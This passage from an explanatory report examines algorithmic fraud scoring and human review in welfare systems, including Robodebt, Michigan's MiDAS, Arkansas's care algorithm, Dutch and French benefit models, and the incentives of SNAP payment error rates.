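| Share of findings that are wrong (share of flagged people who are innocent) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants by the last measure, because flags against them were more often wrong.

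A hypothetical example shows why the last two measures usually give different results. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In group A, 200 people have made an error, and in group B, 100 have. In both groups, a model catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the people who made none.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 60 |
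| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of findings that are wrong | 40% | 60% |

The false positive rates are equal, but a flag in group B is much more likely to be wrong. Suppose the agency wants 40% in both groups:

- If it keeps the 10% false positive rate, group B still has 90 wrong flags. It would then need 135 correct ones, but only 100 people in the group have made an error.
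- If it uses a stricter cut-off for group B and somehow still catches 60 errors, it can allow only 40 wrong flags there. The false positive rate in group B falls to 4.4%, so an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

The agency could instead accept 60% in both groups, but would then have to ignore 67 of the 120 errors it could find in group A.

If a model has the same false positive rate in two groups and catches the same share of errors in each, then by the formula given earlier for a fraud detector, the share of its flags that are wrong depends only on how common errors are in the group. That share can be equal only if the groups make errors equally often or the model never flags an innocent person. Otherwise, to make both the false positive rate and the share of wrong flags equal, the agency has to catch a smaller share of the errors in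 one group. Lighthouse slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A more accurate model can narrow both gaps, though careful design cannot remove the conflict.

Amsterdam chose the second measure in its table, the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the share of flags that were wrong reflected efficiency more than harm. The aim was reasonable, but the measure suited it poorly. The published figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data were innocent, against 40% of the others. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have flagged 26% of innocent Dutch applicants and 34% of innocent non-Dutch ones. An honest applicant who fears an investigation has more reason to care about the false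 positive rate, the share of innocent people who are flagged.

All these measures also depend on knowing which applicants really made errors. Amsterdam's labels came from its own investigators, so if they judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, that would explain part of the higher error rate recorded for that group.

### Scores now in use

France's national family benefits agency, CNAF, dealt with the problem of biased training data better than either Dutch city did. In January 2026 it introduced a new score to help choose which of 13.8 million households to check. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the agency trained the score on 12,000 files that it had picked at random and checked, so the habits of past investigators did not decide who was in the data. The score estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid at least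 €600 over at least six months, which was true of 18% of the random files. It uses logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted answers and converts the total into a probability.

CNAF left out gender, address, nationality, earlier checks and how often people contact the agency. It will not retrain the model for several years, so that the model's own selections cannot feed back into its training data. But a model that is not retrained can become outdated. The previous score used data from October 2015 to March 2017 and remained in use until January 2026, through several reforms of the benefits it covered.

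The new score still rates poorer households as riskier. Receiving minimum income support or the in-work benefit raises the score, and earning more than one and a half times the minimum wage lowers it. CNAF accepts a sensitive input if benefit law explains its link with errors. These inputs pass because the complicated rules for poor households do produce more mistakes, but the extra checks still fall on the people with the least money.

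The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net is challenging CNAF's scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF recognised discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. A later court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026) adds that the study covered both the old and new models. The case was still open in February 2026. CNAF had published the new model's source code in January, but the French rights ombudsman, Défenseur des droits (2026), reported that some benefit agencies had told people late or incompletely about their use of algorithms.

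Nevada's risk score for food assistance comes out every month, and staff can also rank cases by the money at stake. SAS, the supplier, reports that caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results. Nevada faces a possible federal penalty of $52 million. The overpayments show that the tool finds errors, but SAS has not published how many correct cases it flagged, so it is unclear how many families the tool needlessly troubles.

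SAS also plans to keep training the model on new monthly data, and expects it to get better at telling mistakes from fraud. Unless Nevada adds randomly chosen cases, the model will learn mostly from cases it has already flagged. CNAF froze its model to avoid this feedback loop. Training a model to recognise fraud is also harder than training it to recognise a wrong amount, because someone first has to establish what the person intended, which Michigan's MiDAS never did.

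**Australia.** Services Australia, which ran Robodebt, has tried machine learning on both debts and fraud. Officials told a Senate hearing in early 2025 that the debt model picked out backlog cases likely to end with no debt, so that staff could close them quickly, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. About 7% of debt determinations end with no debt. This use of a score is safer than most because a wrong prediction only missorts a file, as long as a person still makes the decision. The model was not on the agency's list of AI uses in July 2026.

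The agency's fraud model has gone further. At the same hearing, officials described their trials as "a long, long way" from deployment, but by July 2026 a model was holding some disaster recovery payments for staff to check, according to Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence*. Although the model doesn't decide claims, a false alarm delays money for someone who may have just lost their home. The agency trained it on claims already proven fraudulent, so it may miss kinds of fraud that nobody has caught.

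It is hard to judge whether the model is fair, because the agency refused to tell Information Age what the model associates with fraud, arguing that this would help fraudsters (*Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts*). That is a reasonable objection to publishing every input, but the agency could still publish error rates by group. An earlier model, built in 2014 and since abandoned, searched ten years of the agency's mainframe records for demographic traits associated with overpayment.

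### Are random checks and caseworkers any better?

Agencies defend risk scores by pointing to the alternatives. Checking people at random wastes effort, they argue, and caseworkers have biases of their own.

Rotterdam's figures give the first argument some support. The city found that its model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 50% more errors per check, 1,000 checks would find about 315 errors instead of 210. Random selection would need 1,500 checks to find 315 errors, and would check 500 more innocent people. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right. But 685 of the 1,000 people checked would still have done nothing wrong, and the model concentrated those checks on young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch. Random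 selection would have given every recipient the same chance of being checked, about one in 30.

In France, about 7% of the 166,000 checks triggered by the old score in 2024 found fraud, so about 154,000 did not. The 7% can't be compared with the 18% of randomly chosen files that had large overpayments, because most overpayments are mistakes rather than fraud.

Random checks are also the only good way to find out how often each group makes errors, so an agency needs some of them even if it uses a score. The extra work is modest. CNAF checks 6,000 random files a year, fewer than one for every 27 checks prompted by its score in 2024. CNAF (2025) records a warning in its ethics working group that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random selection, because the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to give up targeting models.

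The argument that caseworkers are biased too is stronger. Amsterdam's own analysis found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and the city went back to them when it stopped Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias and postponed it several times. But nothing in the pilot suggested that Smart Check would have been fairer, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors.

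Agencies can also reduce the number of errors, which makes the choice of whom to check less important. France now fills in income declarations with figures from employers and benefit agencies, which CNAF expects will prevent many overpayments and underpayments and make many of its checks unnecessary. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. CNAF already uses its data in a similar way, to choose whom to contact about benefits such as the in-work payment. A household picked by mistake gets a message about a benefit it cannot claim.

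## Why did human reviewers not catch the errors?

People took part in many of the wrong decisions described so far, although agencies often answer worries about risk scores and automatic decisions by promising that a person will have the last word. Michigan employees were involved in thousands of false fraud findings, and Dutch staff checked the claims that the model selected. In Arkansas, nurses interviewed disabled people before an algorithm cut their care.

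### Examiners who applied the same rules

Michigan's examiners could decide fraud cases themselves, but they used the same fixed logic trees as MiDAS, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

People handled almost all of the case of Michelle Davison, another of the five claimants who sued. Records described by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan show an employee's name beside every step but one. In October 2014 the agency sent a questionnaire to an address in Flint where, by her account, she no longer lived. A notice sent there later that month came back undeliverable. On 29 December she phoned the agency with a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. Two weeks later the agency issued another fraud finding and demanded that she repay $6,222 in benefits and pay a $740 penalty.

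Davison did not clearly remember when she had moved. But the agency had both the returned letter and her new address, and an examiner free to consider the whole file might have concluded that she had never seen the questions. The logic tree depended only on whether she had answered. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

### Files that arrived without reasons

Dutch caseworkers did not see the scores or the indicators behind them, so they could not tell whether the self-learning model had picked a family because they lived far from the childcare provider or because the parent was not a Dutch citizen. They therefore could not judge whether the reason was a good one.

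Reviewers who compared each claim with the legal requirements could find a missing contract, but they could not tell that the model selected too many foreign parents, because that bias is visible only across many files.

### An algorithm that nobody could explain

Arkansas pays for help at home with tasks such as bathing and eating, so that disabled and elderly people can stay out of nursing homes. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, reports that from 2013 nurses asked each person more than 280 questions and then set the weekly hours of help. From January 2016 the nurses asked the same questions, but an algorithm set the hours instead. It worked like a flowchart, sorting each person into one of 23 groups, each with a number of hours fixed by the state.

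In May 2016 the state found that 47% of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours of care. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of their care. People who seek out a lawyer have probably lost more than most.

A nurse could see that a result looked wrong for the person in the room, but could not change or explain it. The division's director and senior staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm either, and knew of nobody in the department who did. The state had also lost the data it had used to set each group's hours, so nobody could check whether those hours met the group's needs.

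Some results were wrong. During a federal trial in 2016, the founder of the classification system worked out one client's result, and it did not match the result from the state's software. The software company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

The state had a reason for taking the decision away from nurses. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the state had adopted it without proper public notice, and the state asked whether it could award hours without an algorithm. George Failla, a federal official, replied that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", Arkansas Online reported. Kevin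 De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, answered that federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that nurses had used their own judgement alongside an electronic assessment until 2016.

The federal concern is reasonable, since two nurses may give the same person different hours of care. But the state could have kept the algorithm and let nurses send doubtful results to someone who understood it, though the state had no such person.

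### When disagreeing takes more work

CSG, the consultant on Michigan's project, recommended that examiners should need a manager's approval to overrule the software but not to agree with it. This would have favoured the software's decisions. The court's opinion does not show whether the agency adopted the rule.

Suppose an examiner has eight hours to review 40 accusations. Agreeing with one takes 10 minutes, and disagreeing takes 30 because the examiner has to write to a manager. Agreeing with all 40 would take 400 of the 480 minutes. Each disagreement adds 20 minutes, so the examiner has time for only four. If ten of the accusations are false, at least six will stand, however good the examiner's judgement is. Requiring a manager's approval can guard against favours and carelessness, but if only disagreements need it, nobody checks for careless agreements.

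In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how extra work affects people who check AI output. They recruited 2,784 people online and asked each to look at ten tables from company reports and judge whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. They planted errors in some of the figures. Some participants only had to reject a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one.

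The people who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% for the others). The effect was modest, and these were lay people doing an unfamiliar task. In fraud cases, though, the two mistakes are not equally harmful. If an examiner wrongly drops an accusation, the agency loses the penalty but can still recover the overpayment, whereas a Michigan claimant whose accusation is wrongly confirmed could owe a fourfold penalty.

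### Were Michigan's findings better when people took part?

Michigan eventually reviewed both the findings its software made alone and those that involved staff. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final figures.

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
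|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software started the case, then referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93% is for a smaller first batch of about 22,000 computer-only findings (Associated Press, 2017). If the 40,195 findings include that batch, about 75% of the rest were wrong.

Findings were wrong 85% of the time without human involvement and 44% of the time with it. Human review may not explain the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) states that the cases with staff involvement also involved contact with the claimant. Claimants the agency reached could supply evidence, while the software accused many of the others simply for not replying. The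 investigators' cases may therefore have contained more real fraud from the start. If 56% of them were real fraud, an investigator who approved every accusation would still have been wrong in only 44% of cases.

Investigators may also have caught many errors that the review could not show, because it covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and so left out claimants whom investigators had cleared. Suppose investigators received 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were false, as in the computer-only group. If they confirmed all 150 true accusations and 118 of the false ones, 44% of their findings would be wrong, but they would have cleared 732 innocent people. The 44% error rate is therefore consistent with investigators catching none of the false accusations or 86% of them.

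A reversal did not always mean that the person was innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that, halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement, staff had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding rested on averaging a claimant's wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so some of these claimants may have concealed earnings that nobody could now prove.

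That 72% is still the most useful number in the review. Investigators had accepted the averaging rule the software used, and applying it carefully would still have produced wrong results. They also missed simpler errors: in 5% of the reversals, about 340 findings, the claimant had not been overpaid at all.

### Experiments on people who check advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and decided how many would be wrong.

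| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Good chatbot advice helped caseworkers a lot, but those using the best chatbot still scored about 20 percentage points lower than if they had copied all its answers. They were also poor at spotting bad advice. On the easy questions, which they answered best on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

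The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could check the chatbot only against their memories. Officials with a policy manual and a claimant's file might do better. The participants also advise applicants rather than decide claims, and 37% failed an attention check. The researchers kept those people in the main results because real caseworkers are busy and distracted too.

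People catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Participants in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of mistakes such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the definitions, even though the definitions were on the screen. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Income averaging is also an error that reviewers need to understand the definitions to catch, because the employer's total can be correct but used wrongly.

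Judges are much more willing to overrule a machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes frequent overrides and an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes a 2025 study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Adding more information to a statistical model made those judges' decisions easier to predict and the weaker judges' decisions harder to predict, which suggests that the better judges used that information well.

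### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others stress that officials must be free to override it, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. A token human step satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions, and people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training does not stop them from habitually deferring to the machine.

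Green argues more broadly that such rules do harm when the human check fails. In Green's view, they reassure lawmakers and the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and they shift the blame from the agency's leaders and suppliers to junior staff. One example is a 2016 ruling that let Wisconsin judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to affect the sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not remove its errors.

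The Michigan lawsuit supports the point about blame. FAST and CSG, the two contractors still being sued, argued that at least four of the five claimants had no valid claim against them because human examiners had decided those claimants' cases. Judge Lawson rejected this argument because the examiners had applied the same logic trees. A law that required only some human involvement would have allowed the 22,589 findings that involved an investigator, and the state later reversed 44% of those.

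Some reviewers did catch errors. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies in which child welfare workers knew their tools' limits and overrode wrong recommendations, or changed what they entered to get a sensible result. Green mentions a similar finding from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but gives more weight to the many studies in which people did badly. Child welfare workers may have done better because they often have information about a family that the tool lacks.

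Green's claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems is harder to establish, because it rests on examples rather than a comparison of places with and without such rules. Michigan launched automatic fraud findings without promising any human check, so it evidently did not need that reassurance. Green would still allow human review, but would require agencies to first show that it works and win public approval for the system.

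Showing that human review works can be difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the European Union's rules, notes that it is hard to tell whether a system has unduly swayed a reviewer when the right outcome is unknown, as with fairness in hiring. Benefit cases are often easier because payslips can show what someone earned, though not whether the person meant to mislead.

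### When a second look adds information

The detector in the earlier invented example flagged 6,500 people, of whom 1,600 had committed fraud and 4,900 were innocent. These are the results if three different reviewers check all of them:

| Reviewer | Fraudulent cases confirmed | Innocent people accused | Share of findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,600 | 4,900 | 75% |
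| Rejects half at random | 800 | 2,450 | 75% |
| Uses new evidence to confirm 90% of the fraud and clear 90% of the innocent | 1,440 | 490 | 25% |

The reviewer who rejects half the cases at random spares 2,450 innocent people, but the remaining accusations are no more likely to be right than before. According to Green, some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the software as a sign of real oversight. But the number of disagreements alone cannot show whether the reviewer rejects a larger share of the false accusations than of the true ones, which is necessary to make the remaining accusations more reliable.

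To catch the errors, reviewers need evidence that the software did not use. During the 2017 review, Michigan's staff reversed about 1,000 findings after reaching the claimants and learning something new. Such calls take time, and a reviewer with ten minutes per case will mostly reread the information the software has already processed.

Reviewers also need reasons they can test. If an examiner knows that an employer reported $7,800 for a quarter, they can ask for weekly payslips. A caseworker who knows only that a family scored high for living far from its childcare provider has less to check, because a long journey breaks no rule.

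Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse. Arkansas's nurses asked each person more than 280 questions, so they had the evidence, but they could not change the hours. That authority also lets officials act on their own prejudices. One study cited in *Man and machine* found that age, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. An agency could ask reviewers for a short written reason whether they agree or disagree. Both choices would then take similar effort, and the agency could check the written reasons for such patterns.

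## What would proper monitoring have shown, and when?

A reviewer who sees one file at a time can miss an error that affects thousands of people, but someone who counts results across files can find it quickly. Robodebt and MiDAS both produced clear warnings within months of launch. The Dutch benefits office had the data it needed but did not properly examine whom its model selected until late 2019.

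### Robodebt's early warnings

Some warnings came before the online system launched. Scott Britton, an official who worked on it, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the pilot had revealed extensive problems with the software, the letters and many recipients' ability to deal with the department online. Britton resisted pressure to launch, but the department went ahead in September 2016 while he was on leave.

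| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2016 | A department lawyer advised that automatically penalising people who had not replied online ignored the Act's exception for those with a reasonable excuse | The compliance division | Launched with the automatic penalty |
| October 2016 | Many people complained about the scheme | The Ombudsman's office | Began tracking the complaints as an "issue of interest" |
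| 8 November 2016 | An internal report noted a pattern of appeals from the pilot | Department officials | Did not find it concerning |
| 23 November 2016 | A dispute over a $2,495 debt was heading for a hearing whose result would probably become public | The department's lawyers | Advised cancelling the whole debt |
| December 2016 | Complaints about debts and data matching almost tripled | The Ombudsman's office | Told the department it would investigate |
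| Early January 2017 | Karen Harfield, who ran the rollout, suggested declaring a major incident and rechecking the scheme's assumptions | Her superior | Refused angrily, by Harfield's account |

The lawyers had an ordinary reason to settle in November, because a hearing would have cost far more than $2,495. But their advice also noted that the case might bring up the averaging process, and settling removed an early chance to test that process in public.

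The department could also have examined the debts it raised without waiting for complaints. When Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, asked how many were likely to be too high or too low, the department replied that it had not modelled this.

### The rulings that changed nothing

Australians who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it, then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The losing side could ask for a new decision from the second tier, which usually published its decisions.

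The Australian judge Kyrou (2024) reported in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, that between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned income averaging as proof of a debt and about 114 that accepted it. The department therefore lost on this point in almost four out of five of those cases.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the best-known ruling in March 2017. He put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written arguments left two of the questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

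The department's lawyers saw no grounds for challenging Carney's decision. The department accepted the result for that one person but went on averaging other people's income, a practice Carney calls "administrative non-acquiescence". It also failed to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although it had a duty to do so as a government litigant.

The department's justification was that tribunal members disagreed. They did, but the Royal Commission found that the decisions accepting averaging had not considered the laws that might make it unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal could have settled the disagreement, but in May 2018 the internal recommendation was not to appeal, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

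Because the rulings were unpublished, other recipients could not cite them. Kyrou notes that the department's secretary, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, did not hear of them either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

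Carney left the tribunal in 2017 and published his argument the next year. His article and another adverse ruling led the Department of Social Services to seek advice from a law firm. The firm's August 2018 draft concluded that averaging was not permitted, but the department never had the draft finalised.

Robodebt applied the same rule to everybody, so one sound ruling on that rule was enough to cast doubt on every similar debt. But the number of debts grew. The department raised about 133,000 debts in the second half of 2016. In the nine months to March 2019, it sent about 193,000 debt notices, 18.5% more than in the whole previous financial year, according to The Canberra Times' *More than $500m raised as robodebt ramped up*.

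### What Michigan and the Netherlands could have seen

Michigan's judges were throwing out fraud findings by April 2014, but each judge could correct only the case in front of them. The agency's consultant reported missing documents that May, though Government Technology notes that the consultant's reports mostly praised the system's efficiency.

Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who sued the agency, said it should have "turned off the spigot" in April 2014. The software kept issuing fraud findings until August 2015. If it issued its 40,195 findings at a steady pace, about 28,000 came after April 2014, and at the 85% error rate the state later found, about 24,000 of those were wrong.

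The Dutch case needed a different check, comparing the share of foreign applicants among the claims the model selected with their share among all applicants. Suppose 15% of childcare benefit applicants lacked Dutch citizenship, but 30 of the first 100 claims the model selected came from them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 times. Random checks of both groups would then show whether foreign applicants made more mistakes.

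From 2013, when the deputy National Ombudsman questioned the use of nationality, the office had reason to check for unequal treatment, but its evaluations of technical performance and financial results would not have revealed it.

### How few files a check needs

If a share *p* of findings are wrong, the chance that *n* findings picked at random are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of findings that are wrong | Chance that 30 random findings are all right | Random findings needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one error |
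|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 44% | Less than one in a million | 6 |
| 85% | Practically zero | 2 |

The last two rows use the error rates from Michigan's review for findings made with and without an investigator. Checking two randomly chosen computer-only findings would probably have revealed a problem, and checking 30 would have shown how serious it was.

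The 5% row also applies when a sample contains no errors. If an agency checks 59 random findings and all are right, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its findings are wrong, because a higher error rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Small samples are better for detecting a problem than for measuring it. If 20% of a sample of 30 findings are wrong, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, while a sample of 400 would reduce it to about four.

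Such a sample must include people who never replied, since they had the least chance to correct a mistake. The checker also has to use new evidence and apply the law, not just rerun the calculation.

Glenn suggested in April 2017 that the department test "a sizeable sample" of debts, including those of people who had not responded. His case studies show what such checks could find. Six people who had complained to his office had been billed $20,597 between them, which fell to $1,717 after staff reassessed the debts. One woman's debt of $5,874.53 fell to zero. The software had assumed that she worked for an employer all year, but the department's own file showed that it had confirmed with the employer in December 2010 that she had left in November. Because these people had complained, their debts were probably overstated by more than average.

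Staff investigated about 20,000 files a year under the old process, or 80 per working day, so investigating 30 would have taken them less than half a day, plus the wait for employers to answer.

### Why complaints and appeals mislead

Complaints made Robodebt's problems look rare. At least 200,000 people were affected between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. In the same five months, the Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts, about one for every 600 people. The department told Glenn that the complaints it recorded amounted to less than 1% of the letters sent, but he noted that it often resolved people's problems without recording a complaint.

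Many people with false debts simply paid. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, explains that they could not find old payslips, feared they had done something wrong, or assumed the government must be right.

Appeal figures can be misleading in either direction. In this invented example, an agency makes 10,000 fraud findings, and half are wrong.

| | Wrongly accused | Rightly accused | Total |
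|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| People who appeal | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Appeals that succeed | 180 | 5 | 185 |

The agency could correctly report that appeals overturned fewer than 2% of its findings, and a critic could correctly say that it lost 74% of its appeals, but the real error rate is 50%. In Michigan, judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal, while the state's later review reversed about 70% of all the findings it examined. In the Netherlands, appeal results would have reassured the benefits office, because the highest court accepted the office's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

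Another number in the Robodebt debate was also misleading. About 20% of people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing after explaining the discrepancy. Some critics called this the error rate, but Glenn pointed out that it counted people cleared before the department raised any debt, and that the old process had cleared a similar share. But a similar clearance rate does not mean that Robodebt's debts were right. Suppose 50 of every 100 people who get a letter owe nothing, but only 20 can prove it. The department clears those 20 and raises debts against the other 80, including 30 people who owe nothing.

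Appeals also come late. A Robodebt recipient could need two internal reviews before reaching the tribunal. In Michigan, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge in April 2015, according to FOX 17. Even in 2023–24, after Robodebt had ended, the median tribunal case involving Services Australia took 16 weeks. At Robodebt's 2016 pace, the department would have sent 320,000 letters in that time.

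### Measures that reward mistakes

Governments judged Robodebt largely by how much money it would save. In July 2016, before the full launch, the minister's office received what the National Anti-Corruption Commission calls a "glowing" summary of the system's development. By early October the minister had agreed to a proposal to extend the data matching for three more years.

A false debt counts as a success on this measure. In the earlier invented example, the worker owed nothing, but the $6,435 bill would have been added to the total. By early 2017 the department had raised $300 million in debts through the system and collected $24 million, according to SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected*. Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, attributed the gap mostly to repayment plans, some as low as $5 a fortnight. That may well be true, but neither figure shows how much people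 owed. The government later cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging.

Counting fraud findings has the same problem. A system like MiDAS, which treated a failure to reply as fraud, would appear to catch more fraud whenever more letters went to old addresses. A better measure would count only findings that were confirmed by a random check.

### The food assistance error rate

The payment error rate is a better measure than savings because it also counts underpayments. Under the US tax and spending law of 2025, this rate will determine how much most states pay toward food assistance starting in fiscal year 2028.

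| State's payment error rate | Share of benefit costs the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, which would put a state in the top band. A Brookings analysis cited by Blake found that 35 states could have to pay based on that year's rates. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026), a nonprofit's guide for states, warns that two-thirds of states face bills of at least $100 million a year unless they reduce their rates to 6% or below. Some states say they might have to stop offering food assistance.

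The rate covers only money that states pay out. If a state wrongly rejects an eligible family, the mistake is counted in a separate measure that does not affect the state's share of the cost. The rate also excludes small errors. The cut-off was $57 in 2025, according to *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, an analysis by leppekja on a personal website.

In an invented example, a state pays 100,000 households an average of $200 a month. It then rejects 5,000 eligible households with irregular earnings because a document is missing. Their benefits were hard to calculate, so half the money they had received was in error.

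| | Before the rejections | After the rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefits | $20 million | $19 million |
| Amount paid in error | $2.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Payment error rate | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| State's share of the cost | 15%, or $3 million | 10%, or $1.9 million |

The state saves $1.1 million a month, its official accuracy improves, and 5,000 eligible families lose $1 million in food assistance.

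Critics quoted by Blake worry about this incentive. Kevin Thompson, who runs an investment firm, says that states could cut spending by demanding more proof from people who qualify. The finance writer Michael Ryan notes that a state's numbers could improve while an eligible family goes without benefits. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia answer that their AI tools only help staff, who still make the decisions. Nevada officials add that their tool has not caused wrongful denials or delays.

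The critics are right about the incentive, but they have not shown that it is causing states to wrongly reject more people. Enrolment has fallen since the law passed, but that could have several causes. According to leppekja, states have manipulated the payment error rate before by misreporting cases and using disallowed policies. The states' answer is about who makes each decision, and it does not address how the incentive affects the amount of proof those people demand. Publishing the wrongful denial rate beside the payment error rate would help settle the question.

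States can also reduce errors without rejecting anyone. U.S. Digital Response found a worker with more than 2,000 assigned tasks and recommends simplifying caseworkers' jobs, since overloaded staff make mistakes that cost both the state and families.

### What to measure, and who must be able to act

| Measurement | How to get it | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that are wrong | Check a random sample with new evidence | MiDAS's false fraud findings |
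| Share of rejections that are wrong | Recheck random rejected claims | Families whom the payment error rate leaves out |
| Unanswered and returned letters | Count them every week | Robodebt debts based on silence |
| Selection by group | Compare selected claims with random ones | The Dutch model's extra checks on foreign parents |
| Legal outcomes | Collect every ruling, settlement and cancelled debt | The tribunal's repeated objections to averaging |

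The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on their tribunal cases, including how often they lose or settle. If the reports left out settlements, an agency could improve its record by cancelling debts it expected to lose at the tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that significant tribunal decisions reach senior officials and that the Department of Social Services have a system for bringing them to its secretary. It also proposed an independent body to audit automated decisions and better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

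Even an outside monitor can check the wrong things. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations in Glenn's report while the department was still averaging incomes. Those recommendations concerned the system's usability, transparency and fairness, so progress on them did not make the debts lawful.

Senior officials may not follow a ruling even when they are told about it. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review some debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal decision that August had cast doubt on its method. The method, income apportionment, is another way of dividing earnings between fortnights. This time the department at least disagreed in public, so people with such debts could learn of the ruling.

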